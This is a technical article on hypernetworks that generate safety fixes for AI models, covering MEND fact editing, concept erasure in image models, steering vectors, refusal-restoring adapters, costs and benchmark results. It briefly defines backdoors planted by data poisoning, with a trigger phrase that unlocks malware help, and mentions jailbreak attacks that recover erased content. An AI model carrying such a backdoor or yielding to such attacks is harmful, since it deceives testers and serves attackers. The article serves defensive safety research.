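# Safety interventions generated by hypernetworks, and the risks of relying on one generator

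## What hypernetworks are and how one can produce a safety fix

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another neural network. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how a network turns an input into an output. A developer normally finds them by training, which means running the network on examples, scoring its errors with a function called the loss, and adjusting each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives these directions. A hypernetwork must itself be trained first, which can take a lot of compute, but it can then produce weights for the other network in one forward pass (a single run from input to output), with no further training.

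Since 2021, researchers have built such networks to change the behavior of finished AI models, for instance to correct a wrong answer, stop an image model from drawing nudity, or restore refusals that a language model lost in later training. Here, "generator" means a network that does this, and "target model" means the model it changes.

### From whole networks to small changes

The term "hypernetwork" comes from *HyperNetworks*, by Ha, Dai and Le (2016). In their simplest design, each layer $j$ of the main network has a short list of numbers $z^j$, called an embedding, and the hypernetwork $g$ turns that list into the layer's weights: $K^j = g(z^j)$. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, they replaced a layer of 12,544 weights with an embedding of 4 numbers and a hypernetwork of 4,240 weights, so there were fewer numbers to learn. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's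 work on "fast weights" in the early 1990s, in which one network adjusts the weights of another to suit the context.

Safety work applies the same mechanism to a large finished model. The model's own weights stay frozen, and the generator outputs only a change to add to them. The change depends on the generator's conditioning input, which can be a policy text, a gradient, an existing add-on for the model, or a sample of the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt). Target size is no longer much of a barrier. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a generator that turns documents into weight changes for a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times larger than any earlier target in that area.

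Definitions of "hypernetwork" vary. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) reserves the term for networks trained on how well the target network does its task. Several of the safety generators learn by copying finished weights instead, and one of them outputs a vector to add to the activations. The broader definition, any network that outputs weights or another internal change for a second network, fits this literature better.

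### One search per target, or one search for all of them

Suppose a company has a model with weights $\theta$ and wants the behavior that some request $c$ describes, say "do not give dosages for prescription drugs". The ordinary route is fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. It searches for a change $\Delta$ to the weights:

$$\Delta^*_c = \arg\min_{\Delta} \; L_c(\theta + \Delta)$$

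Here $L_c$ is the loss for that request, which measures how far the changed model's behavior is from what the company wants. Each new request needs a new search, usually from scratch.

With a generator $H$, the search runs over the generator's own weights $\phi$, and it runs once:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)} \left[ L_c\big(\theta + H_\phi(c)\big) \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $p(c)$ is the distribution of conditioning inputs that the developer trains on. After training, the developer feeds in a new $c$ and adds the output $H_\phi(c)$ to $\theta$. In some systems, the model varies rather than the request, so $\theta$ also changes from case to case and $c$ has to include information about the model that needs fixing.

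In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) treats this as one instance of amortization, a general technique that spreads computation across many problems. It can save a lot of time. In Amos's example from statistical inference, a trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving the same batch from scratch takes eight seconds.

Amortization saves money only if there are enough targets. If training the generator costs $G$, one fine-tuning run costs $T$ and one forward pass costs $g$, the generator is cheaper once the number of targets exceeds $G/(T-g)$. A generator that costs as much to train as 500 fine-tuning runs would waste money if used for only one model and one rule, and would start to save money at around the 500th target.

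The formula also has two properties that matter for safety. First, it minimizes an average, so a generator that handles 999 out of 1,000 requests perfectly and fails completely on the other one scores as nearly perfect, even if the failed request concerned nerve agents. Second, it constrains $H$ only on the inputs that $p(c)$ contains, so the developer relies on the generator to extrapolate to any others.

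The amortization gap is how much worse the generated change is than one optimized separately for the same target:

$$\text{gap}(c) = L_c\big(\theta + H_\phi(c)\big) - L_c\big(\theta + \Delta^*_c\big)$$

In theory, this can't be negative if both methods choose from the same kinds of change. It can be negative in practice because a fine-tuning run may get stuck on a poor solution, while Amos points out that the generator can use what it learned from related problems.

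### Why the output has to be small

A generator that wrote out every weight of a large language model would be absurdly big. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is what makes the approach feasible. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns an update with a restricted shape:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

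If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is a small number called the rank. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ hold 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 in total, which is 256 times fewer. However, $BA$ can then change the layer's output along at most eight independent directions. The small matrices for a whole model together form an adapter. A developer can store it separately, swap it for another, or add it into $W_0$, in which case the model runs no slower than before.

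The saving matters even more for a generator than for ordinary fine-tuning, because a generator's standard last layer needs one weight for every pairing of a hidden unit with an output number. With 512 hidden units, that layer would need 8.6 billion weights to output the full 4096 by 4096 matrix, but only about 34 million to output the rank-8 version. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) presents a general-purpose generator of this kind, which takes a plain-language description of a task and returns an adapter for it. Most of that generator's parameters are in its output layer.

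Even an adapter contains a lot of numbers to predict at once. Two hundred matrices of the size above would need 13 million, but Amos says direct prediction tends to work best for hundreds or thousands. Designers therefore simplify the task further. One way is to reuse the same adapter weights in every layer of the target, as *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) does for adapters that follow safety policies. Another is to cut all the matrices into pieces of equal width, so that a single network can produce the pieces for any layer.

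### Two ways to train a generator

The first way is reconstruction. The developer starts with a library of interventions that somebody has already made one at a time, and trains the generator to copy them:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_c \left\| H_\phi(c) - \Delta^*_c \right\|^2$$

In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to concept erasure, which means making an image model unable to draw a given thing. They ran an existing erasure method on each concept, saved several snapshots of the adapter during each run, and paired the snapshots with prompts that describe the concept. They then trained a generator to produce the adapter from the prompt. Training the generator to copy weights doesn't require running the target model, which helps when that model is huge.

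The generator does require a library of adapters. In *UnHype*, another erasure system, Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) object that building such a library means training and storing a separate adapter for every concept, which is the work the generator was supposed to replace. The objection is fair, but its force depends on how well the generator handles concepts outside its library. Training fifty teacher adapters is worthwhile if the generator can then produce thousands of usable ones, but much less so if it can produce only sixty.

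A subtler problem with reconstruction is that the right answer isn't unique. Doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, so two teachers can have identical effects even when their weights are far apart. A generator that minimizes squared error will output the average of the two, which may not be a good answer even if both teachers are. For example, two teachers of length 1 at right angles to each other have an average of length 0.71. Sun and colleagues derive this shrinkage for their snapshots and correct for it by rescaling each generated piece to its proper size. Starting every teacher from the same initial weights also helps, because it keeps the teachers comparable.

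Amos notes that squared error does not take the objective into account, so two predictions equally far from the teacher can differ widely in how well they perform. A small numerical error in one part of a safety adapter might have no effect, while an error of the same size elsewhere might switch off refusals.

End-to-end training instead optimizes the generator based on the target model's behavior. At each step, the training program draws a conditioning input, runs the generator, adds the result to the frozen target, and runs the target on examples. It then scores the target's outputs and passes the gradient back through the target into the generator, updating only $\phi$. This directly optimizes the amortized objective from above. It needs no teachers, and changes that work equally well score the same. It does need examples of the right behavior for each conditioning input, full access to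 the target's weights, and enough memory to run the target forwards and backwards at every step.

The loss also has to penalize side effects, or the generator may fix the problem in a way that ruins the model's other behavior. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an editing system, MEND, whose loss has one term for producing the corrected answer and another that penalizes changes in behavior on unrelated inputs.

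UnHype's training method falls between the two main ones. Its generator takes a concept and a step number $s$, and outputs the adapter that $s$ steps of ordinary training would produce. The developers train the generator so that the difference between its outputs for steps $s$ and $s+1$ matches the update computed from the erasure loss at that point, which requires no finished adapter. Some other systems combine the two main methods, and others, such as Text-to-LoRA, can be trained with either.

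End-to-end training seems the more natural fit for safety because it targets behavior, which is what matters, though only on the examples in its training set. Reconstruction copies whatever the teachers contain, including faults that nobody tested for.

### The basic safety vocabulary

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned to produce language, using example replies and judgments about which of two replies is better. This behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so later training can disrupt it.

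The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. If 35 of 700 such prompts get harmful answers, the rate is 5%. Some papers call this the attack success rate. A second AI model usually judges the answers, so readers need to know which prompts and which judge were used to interpret the rate. A model that refuses everything scores zero, which is why papers also report performance on ordinary tasks.

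A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to a model's activations to change its behavior, for example to make its answers more cautious. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $\Delta$ is the steering vector, the model continues its computation from $h + \Delta$. The weights don't change. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator to produce such vectors from written instructions.

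A backdoor is hidden bad behavior that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. For example, a model might refuse all requests for malware unless the prompt contains a particular odd phrase. Ordinary testing is likely to miss this because the testers don't know the phrase. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means tampering with the training data or the training updates.

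*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) lists four properties that a good edit, or correction to a single answer, should have. They suit other safety fixes about as well. Suppose a model wrongly answers that it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia. A reliable edit corrects the answer to that question. A general edit also corrects it for rewordings such as "can I clean the bath with both?". A local edit doesn't change the answer about vinegar and baking soda. An efficient edit takes little time and memory. Amortization by itself provides only efficiency, so the other three properties have to come from training.

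### Why safety is a candidate

Amortization suits problems that recur many times in similar form, and model safety has become one, partly because of LoRA. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, take up about 354 gigabytes as adapters and 35 terabytes as full copies. Needing so little storage encourages people to make more adapters. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) reports that public hubs now host hundreds of thousands of them, and proposes a generator called NeWTral to repair them.

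Many of these copies are less safe than their makers intended. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's harmful-response rate rose from under 5% to over 40% after benign fine-tuning. This is possibly because refusals can depend heavily on the first few words of a reply, so a small change there can turn a refusal into an answer. An adapter may also be applied to a base model that never learned to refuse, in which case the repair has to supply the missing safety training.

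The standard remedy is to fine-tune again with safety examples mixed in. Someone who downloads a medical adapter typically has neither the medical data nor safety examples, and wouldn't want to fine-tune every adapter they download. A pre-trained generator would let them skip this extra fine-tuning.

The work also grows with the number of rules. If a provider wants to switch each of $n$ safety policies on or off for different customers, there are $2^n$ combinations, which is 256 for eight policies and more than a million for twenty. Training a separate model for each would be impractical. Concept erasure needs only one training run per concept, but Wójcik and colleagues note that erasing 100 celebrities separately still takes 100 runs, each with its own settings to tune. They also acknowledge that their generator takes about as much training as ordinary adapters when there are only a few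 concepts to erase.

The existing generators differ in what they produce and how often they run. MEND runs once per correction and NeWTral once per adapter. The erasure systems can run on every prompt. This lets the fix adapt to the prompt's wording, but it also means that every request has to pass through the generator.

| Kind of output | What the generator reads | What it returns | How its developers train it | System |
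|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The fine-tuning gradient for one corrected answer | A low-rank change to chosen weight matrices | End-to-end | MEND (Mitchell and colleagues) |
| Erasure | The text of a concept or prompt | A LoRA adapter that stops an image model from drawing the concept, and is close to zero for unrelated prompts | Reconstruction in HyperErase; matching of training steps in UnHype | HyperErase (Sun, Zhong and colleagues); UnHype (Wójcik and colleagues) |
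| Steering vector | A written instruction and, in some versions, the user's prompt or the target's activations on it | One vector to add to the target's activations | Mainly end-to-end | HyperSteer (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues) |
| Policy adapter | Embeddings of safety policies, with a mask that switches individual policies off | A LoRA adapter that makes a reasoning model follow the remaining policies | End-to-end | Compliance2LoRA (Pathmanathan and Huang) |
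| Safety side network | A fine-tuned model's activations, averaged over a small set of prompts | The weights of a small network that runs beside the model and diverts harmful prompts to a refusal | Both methods together | HyperSafe (Aliev and colleagues) |
| Repaired adapter | An existing adapter that lacks refusals | An adapter of the same shape, meant to refuse harmful requests and keep its expertise | Reconstruction | NeWTral (Arazzi and colleagues) |

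## Experiments on changing one fact, concept or behavior at a time

Generators with very narrow targets have been tested the longest. They change one answer a model gives, one thing an image model can draw, or one feature of a model's writing. Because the target is so specific, researchers can check fairly directly whether the change worked and what else it disturbed.

### How MEND corrects one answer

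MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use to correct an answer, such as the one about mixing bleach and ammonia. For each weight matrix, this gradient is a matrix of the same size that suggests a change to every weight. Applying these changes directly tends to overfit to the single example. The model gets the exact question right, but it may still fail on rewordings, and some of its other answers may get worse. MEND's generator takes the gradient as input and outputs a better set of changes.

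The obstacle is size. The gradient of a matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns has $d^2$ entries. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that even a plain linear map from such a gradient to a rank-1 update would need $2d^3$ weights, which is two trillion when $d$ is 10,000. But the gradient for a single example contains far less information than its size suggests. If $u$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers leaving it, then

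$$\nabla_W L = \delta u^\top$$

This is an outer product, which means that the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is just $\delta_i$ times $u_j$. Two vectors therefore determine the whole matrix. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the generator has to read 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It maps this pair of vectors to a new pair, and MEND builds the edit from the new pair:

$$(\tilde u, \tilde\delta) = g_\phi(u, \delta), \qquad \tilde W = W - \alpha\, \tilde\delta\, \tilde u^\top$$

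Here $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. A real question contains many tokens (words or pieces of words), and each contributes its own pair of vectors. The generator transforms the pairs separately and adds the results.

A made-up layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why rewriting the vectors helps. Suppose the first input is active for any question about mixing household chemicals, and the second only for bleach with ammonia. The question to correct enters the layer as $u = (2, 1)$, a rewording of it as $(1, 1)$, and a question about vinegar and baking soda as $(2, 0)$. Let $\delta = (1, -2)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. An edit changes the layer's output for any input $x$ by $-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,(\tilde u \cdot x)$, so the size of the side effect depends on how much $\tilde u$ overlaps with $x$. The raw gradient uses $u$ itself, which overlaps heavily with the vinegar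 question. Suppose the generator leaves $\delta$ alone and replaces $u$ with $\tilde u = (0, 5)$:

| Question | Input to the layer | Output change, raw gradient | Output change, rewritten pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach and ammonia | (2, 1) | (−0.5, 1.0) | (−0.5, 1.0) |
| Rewording of it | (1, 1) | (−0.3, 0.6) | (−0.5, 1.0) |
| Vinegar and baking soda | (2, 0) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0) |

The raw gradient changes the answer to the vinegar question more than the answer to the reworded bleach question. The rewritten pair has its full effect on both versions of the bleach question and none on the vinegar question. A real generator doesn't have the vinegar question as input when it makes the edit, so it must have learned from its training data which parts of $u$ unrelated questions tend to share.

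It learns this from two losses. At each training step, the program draws a question with its new answer, a reworded version $x'_e$ with answer $y'_e$, and a random unrelated input $x_{loc}$. It makes the edit and then scores the edited model:

$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde\theta}(y'_e \mid x'_e), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big)$$

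The first loss, $L_e$, is small when the edited model gives the new answer to the rewording. The second, $L_{loc}$, uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to compare the model's predictions on the unrelated input before and after the edit. Because $L_{loc}$ compares whole distributions, it penalizes an edit that makes the model less sure of an unrelated answer, even if the answer stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues use $0.1\,L_e + L_{loc}$ as the total loss in all their experiments.

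MEND's success depends partly on how its generator is initialized and how its inputs are scaled. The generator is initialized to return its input unchanged, so training starts from ordinary fine-tuning and improves on it. Without this initialization, edit success on a small text-generation model fell from 86% to 27%. Without rescaling the inputs to a standard range, it fell to 2%.

### What MEND achieved, and where it broke

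Edit success is the edited model's average accuracy on the corrected question and its rewordings. On T5-XL, a question-answering model with 2.8 billion parameters, MEND scored 88% and fine-tuning on the single example scored 58%. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the scores were 88% and 80%, and fine-tuning damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text about four times as much as MEND did. KnowledgeEditor, an earlier editor that also used a hypernetwork, scored at most 4% on models of this size. On the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, MEND's lead was smaller, at 89% to 87%. Training the generator took less than a day on one GPU.

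The new answers in these tests were plausible but often false. For the question-answering data, they included another model's top guesses, and for a fact-checking task, they were random true-or-false labels. This is reasonable for measuring whether an edit works, but it means the generator learned to install whatever answer the user supplies.

In one of the paper's examples, a MEND edit that corrected the name of Mexico's president spread too far, and the edited model gave the same name for the vice president. A network can represent a reworded question and a related but different question in very similar ways. This kind of error would matter more in a safety fix, where an edit that stops a model from recommending one dangerous drug combination could easily make it warn against a safe one.

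Mitchell and colleagues also tried making several edits at once by adding the updates together. On BART-base, a question-answering model with 139 million parameters, edit success fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125. (The 89% is from their table, but their text gives 96%.) Accuracy on other questions dropped by only about one percentage point, so the edits mostly interfered with each other rather than with the model's other answers.

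### Later editors: batches, consequences and long sequences

Mazzia and colleagues distinguish between single edits, batches of edits applied together, and sequences in which each edit is applied to a model that earlier edits have already changed. MEND is trained for single edits and, with a modified setup, for small batches.

MALMEN, a 2023 successor to MEND by Tan, Zhang and Fu, is designed for large batches of edits. It replaces MEND's sum with a least-squares fit, which finds one update whose effect on each edit's inputs is as close as possible to the intended effect. This reduces interference between edits that arrive together, but it gives much less protection when edits arrive one after another, as they would at a company that fixes errors as users report them.

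PropMEND deals with a different weakness, which is that edited models often can't use what they have just learned. A model that has received the fact "Keir Starmer is prime minister of the UK" may repeat it word for word but fail to say which party the prime minister belongs to. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, traced this to MEND's training objective, which only rewards correct answers to rewordings. They rewarded correct answers to questions about the consequences of the fact instead:

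$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\tilde\theta}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

Here $q_1$ to $q_P$ are questions whose answers depend on both the new fact and something the model has already learned, and $a_1$ to $a_P$ are those answers. The generator also read the gradient of plain text rather than of a question and answer, and it edited lower layers of the model.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, using RippleEdit, a set of facts with follow-up questions. On questions whose answer doesn't appear in the new fact, PropMEND scored 22.4%, the next best editor 12.7%, the unedited model 9.2% and MEND 8.2%. Putting the fact in the prompt also scored 22.4%. On questions whose answer does appear in the fact, PropMEND scored 75.7% and the prompt 36.7%, but ordinary further training on the fact reached 76.0%. That training cut accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same from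 27.7% to 16.0%, whereas PropMEND raised it to 35.4%. An edit that simply left those facts alone wouldn't raise accuracy on them, so the generator may also have picked up the dataset's style of question, which would help with every answer.

Liu and colleagues then built a cleaner test using invented people whose life stories included real countries, such as a man born in the US who later moved to South Korea. The model had to answer questions like "What is the currency of the country that he was born in?" PropMEND got 64.0% right when its training had covered the same kinds of entity and relation, and 17.7% in the hardest setting, where it had covered neither. It still beat the other editors in the hardest setting, but most of its ability to carry a fact through to its consequences was specific to the types of consequence covered in its training.

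Long sequences are the subject of Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*. They build on RLEdit, a 2025 system that trains the generator over a whole series of edits and scores each new edit partly on whether the preceding ones still hold. HiEdit adds a second generator that chooses where to edit. For each correction, it reads the gradients from all the candidate layers and picks a fixed number of them, and the first generator then writes updates for those layers only. The training program compares the result with what would have happened if it had edited every layer:

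$$r_{high} = r(\text{chosen layers}) - r(\text{all layers})$$

The layer-choosing generator gets a positive reward only if editing fewer layers gave a better result. It ended up editing half of the layers for each correction. Which layers it edits seems to matter mostly for side effects. With randomly chosen layers, success on the edited questions was nearly the same (80–81%, against 82%), but the score on unrelated questions was 30–34% instead of 48%.

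Wang and colleagues compared HiEdit with ten other editors by applying 8,000 corrections, one at a time, to Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They used two standard sets of facts, zsRE and CounterFact. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Editor | Uses a generator | zsRE, edited | zsRE, unrelated | CounterFact, edited | CounterFact, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 36.6 | 38.6 | 7.2 | 89.8 |
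| Fine-tuning | No | 9.2 | 2.0 | 65.2 | 44.0 |
| AlphaEdit | No | 16.2 | 3.9 | 73.1 | 48.5 |
| MEND | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| MALMEN | Yes | 5.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | Yes | 81.4 | 42.7 | 66.4 | 44.8 |
| HiEdit | Yes | 82.1 | 48.4 | 66.5 | 45.7 |

MEND and MALMEN destroyed the model when used for thousands of successive edits. After a few hundred edits, the gradients that MEND takes as input come from a model unlike any in its training. This shows how badly a generator can fail when its target has drifted from the model it trained on, but it isn't a fair measure of what the two methods do well, since nobody designed them for that many successive edits.

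Editors that don't use a generator are closer to those that do than the zsRE results suggest. AlphaEdit, which calculates each update with a formula, does better on CounterFact. Wang and colleagues object that the usual CounterFact scoring is lenient with long answers. When every token had to be right, HiEdit scored 31.7%, RLEdit 27.9% and AlphaEdit 11.6%. Generators trained on long sequences therefore probably do lead in this setting, although the developers of one of them ran the comparison. Even with HiEdit, more than two thirds of the corrections weren't in place at the end. Generated updates can also fail when they contradict something strongly encoded in the model.

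HiEdit preserved the model's general ability better than the other editors did. After 10,000 edits, the model's scores on most of the standard language tasks tested were comparable to the original model's, while scores with the other editors had mostly dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

### Erasing concepts

The target for erasing a concept is harder to define than the target for editing a fact. A factual question has one right answer, but a developer who wants to stop an image model from drawing a particular celebrity needs every prompt that could lead to such an image to fail, and those prompts are endless.

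In the first attempt with a hypernetwork, Lara Rangel, Schoepf and colleagues (2024, *Learning to Forget using Hypernetworks*) worked with classifiers of handwritten digits that had only two or seven hidden units. Their system, HyperForget, generates a complete set of weights rather than an adapter. They saved 1.9 million snapshots from training runs of the smaller classifier and 3.7 million from the larger one, and recorded each snapshot's loss on each digit. They then trained a generator to produce weights that match a requested list of losses. To make a classifier forget the digit 2, the user requests a high loss on 2 and a low loss on the other digits.

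Lara Rangel and colleagues generated many sets of weights and kept the best, because individual outputs varied a lot. All the classifiers they selected scored zero on the forgotten digits. On the remaining digits, the seven-unit classifiers mostly scored between 91% and 95%, about the same as classifiers that the researchers retrained without the forgotten digits, although one version of the generator reached only 74% when forgetting the digit 2. The researchers also made the problem easier by choosing half of the digits in advance as ones the generator would never have to forget.

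The seven-unit classifier has roughly 5,600 weights, while the generator has, by a rough count, more than 300 million. This gives no evidence that the method would work for a large model, and the researchers don't claim that it would. They also point out that the generator still contains the forgotten knowledge. Someone with access to it can request a classifier that recognizes the digit 2, so the method can't be used where the law requires actual deletion.

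UnHype, from 2026, is a much more practical design. Image models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by an embedding of the prompt. UnHype's generator takes as input the same embedding, a list of 768 numbers from a text encoder called CLIP, and the number of an unlearning step. It returns a LoRA adapter for the layers that connect the prompt to the picture.

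For a forbidden prompt, the adapter should steer the model toward a replacement that the developer chooses, called the mapping concept. For "a bird", it might be "a ground". If $\epsilon(c)$ is the noise that the original model would remove for prompt $c$, and $c_m$ is the mapping concept, then the modified model should remove

$$\epsilon_{target} = \epsilon(c_m) - \gamma\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(c_m)\big)$$

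With $\gamma = 0$, the model would draw the ground. A larger $\gamma$ also pushes the picture away from anything birdlike. A second loss penalizes the generator when its adapter for a concept the developer wants to keep differs from its initial, near-zero adapter.

The mapping concept controls how far the erasure spreads. When Wójcik and colleagues mapped "a chain saw" to an empty prompt, the model also had trouble drawing hand saws and power drills. With a sensible replacement, it could still draw those tools.

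#### Objects

For the basic object test, Wójcik and colleagues trained three separate generators on Stable Diffusion 1.4, to erase airplanes, ships and birds. An automatic classifier recognized the erased object in 6.6% of images on average, down from 98.1% with the original model. With MACE, the best of the older methods, the figure was 9.1%. Other objects were nearly unaffected. The classifier recognized them in 96.2% of images, compared with 98.7% originally.

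Synonyms of the erased words produced a recognizable object 7.7% of the time. The paper presents this as generalization to unseen words, but that is doubtful for airplanes, because all three test synonyms ("aircraft", "plane" and "jet") are also in the appendix's list of training concepts.

A single generator also erased ten object classes at once, leaving 3% of the images recognizable. The most informative test used groups of similar things, with two members of each group to erase and three to keep. Here the averages look good. The classifier recognized 9.0% of the erased classes and 83.3% of the kept ones, against 86.6% of the kept ones for the original model. The individual results were much less even:

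- Erasing golden retrievers and labradors cut recognition of the Chesapeake Bay retriever, which was supposed to survive, from 93.3% to 16.0%. German shepherds and pugs scored 100%.
- Erasing two kinds of cat roughly halved recognition of the Egyptian cat, from 95.0% to 46.5%. One of the cats to erase, the tiger cat, was still recognizable in 30.5% of its images.

Minimizing an average allowed the generator to do badly on the closest neighbors, which matter most for precision, because it did well on most of the others.

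#### Celebrities

The celebrity test comes closest to the purpose of amortization. One generator learned to erase 100 famous people while leaving 100 others alone. A face recognition program identified the erased people in 0.46% of their images, compared with 3.52% for MACE, and the others in 86.4% of theirs, compared with 81.8% for MACE. The result shows that one generator can store 100 erasures without much interference between them, which would be useful to a provider with a long list of complaints. But all of the erased names were in the training set, so the test doesn't show whether the generator could erase a new person from the name alone.

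#### Explicit content

The test for explicit content used 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate images and NudeNet, a detector that counts exposed body parts. The count fell from 743 with the original Stable Diffusion to 8 with UnHype. The best earlier methods got 9 and 18. On Flux, a newer and larger image model, the count fell from 605 to 32, compared with 173 for the best earlier method. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed. The Stable Diffusion version needed only five training concepts, such as "nudity" and "erotic art".

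It also resisted two published attacks that search for prompts that bring back erased content. One attack failed in all 95 attempts and the other succeeded once, while both worked about 90% of the time on the original model. Wójcik and colleagues attribute this to the generator's input being a single embedding of the whole prompt, which barely changes when the wording changes slightly.

The same property causes mistakes. The generator partly suppressed "nude color lipstick", "a naked mole rat in a burrow" and a medical anatomy illustration, apparently because words like "nude" put the embedding close to the forbidden region.

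Generating the adapter made each image take only 5.8% longer than with the original model, compared with 4.6% longer for a fixed adapter. UnHype works very well for erasing a single concept, but training it took about two and a half hours, whereas the quickest existing method erases one concept in under half a minute.

### Steering what a model writes

HyperSteer generates a steering vector instead of new weights. A user supplies a written target, such as "use C/C++ programming syntax", along with an ordinary prompt. The generator is a copy of the target model with its last few layers removed and some extra parts added. It reads the written target and, at each of its layers, the activations that the target model produces for the user's prompt. HyperSteer then adds the resulting vector to the target model's activations at one layer, for every token. Since the vector depends on the prompt as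 well as the written target, the same target can produce a different vector for a recipe than for a geometry question.

HyperSteer (Sun et al.) trains and tests its hypernetwork on AxBench, a benchmark with about 16,000 steering targets. Most are fairly mundane, such as "references to legal terminology" or "references to Java interfaces". A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the target, responding to the prompt, and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

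The target models were the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The comparison that matters is with prompting, where the user just puts an instruction in front of the question:

| Method | 2B, seen targets | 2B, unseen targets | 9B, seen targets | 9B, unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
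| HyperSteer without access to the prompt | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector per target) | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |

HyperSteer matched prompting on targets from its training set. On unseen targets, it fell short of prompting by about 20% on the smaller model and 14% on the larger one. That is still better than ReFT-r1, the strongest earlier steering method in the comparison, which can't handle unseen targets because it trains a separate vector for each one. HyperSteer did much better with access to the prompt, which suggests that a single fixed direction per concept is too crude.

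Performance on unseen targets grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training targets, from 10 up to the full 16,000, so each doubling of the training set added about the same amount. Performance was still rising at 16,000, which is encouraging, but at this rate closing the remaining gap to prompting could take many times more targets than AxBench contains.

The training cost gives a concrete case of amortization paying off. A ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) to train. Sun and colleagues measured how much training HyperSteer needs per target to reach the same loss, and fitted a curve to the results, where $c$ is the number of targets:

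$$f(c) \approx 87.7 + 1521\, e^{-0.0034\,c}$$

With ten targets, HyperSteer uses more than twice as much compute per target as separate training. The two methods use the same amount at around 280 targets. With thousands of targets, HyperSteer's compute levels off near 88 teraFLOPs per target, between one-eighth and one-seventh of what separate training uses.

The HyperSteer paper also compared training the generator to copy finished ReFT-r1 vectors with training it end to end on the target model's output. For the simplest version of HyperSteer, the two methods performed about equally well. This is mild evidence against the idea that end-to-end training is always better, although a steering vector is much smaller than an adapter and so may be easier to copy.

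*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes FLAS, a newer system that changes the activations in a series of small steps instead of adding a single vector. At each step, a network takes the concept and the current activations and outputs a direction, and the program moves the activations a short distance that way. The resulting paths curve and differ from token to token, which a single added vector can't reproduce. FLAS scored 1.015 on unseen targets with the 2B model and 1.113 with the 9B model. Both are above the prompting scores in the table, though only barely for the 9B model.

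### What steering does to the rest of the model

AxBench measures only two kinds of damage, irrelevance and poor fluency. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods on a wider set of measures, called SteerScope, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* Its eleven measures of side effects cover fluency, knowledge, mathematics, reading, instruction following, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), social bias and truthfulness. They retrained the methods on the same new data and ran them on the same two Gemma models.

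No activation steering method, including HyperSteer and FLAS, expressed the target more strongly than prompting on either model without also causing more side effects overall. Side effects generally rose as the researchers increased a method's strength. Some methods beat prompting on particular measures. The overall measure weights all eleven side effects equally, so a developer who cared mainly about jailbreaks might rank the methods differently.

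They also checked whether the effects carry over from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. These are the changes for the 2B model, on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in expressing the target (English / other) | Loss of relevance (English / other) | Loss of fluency (English / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
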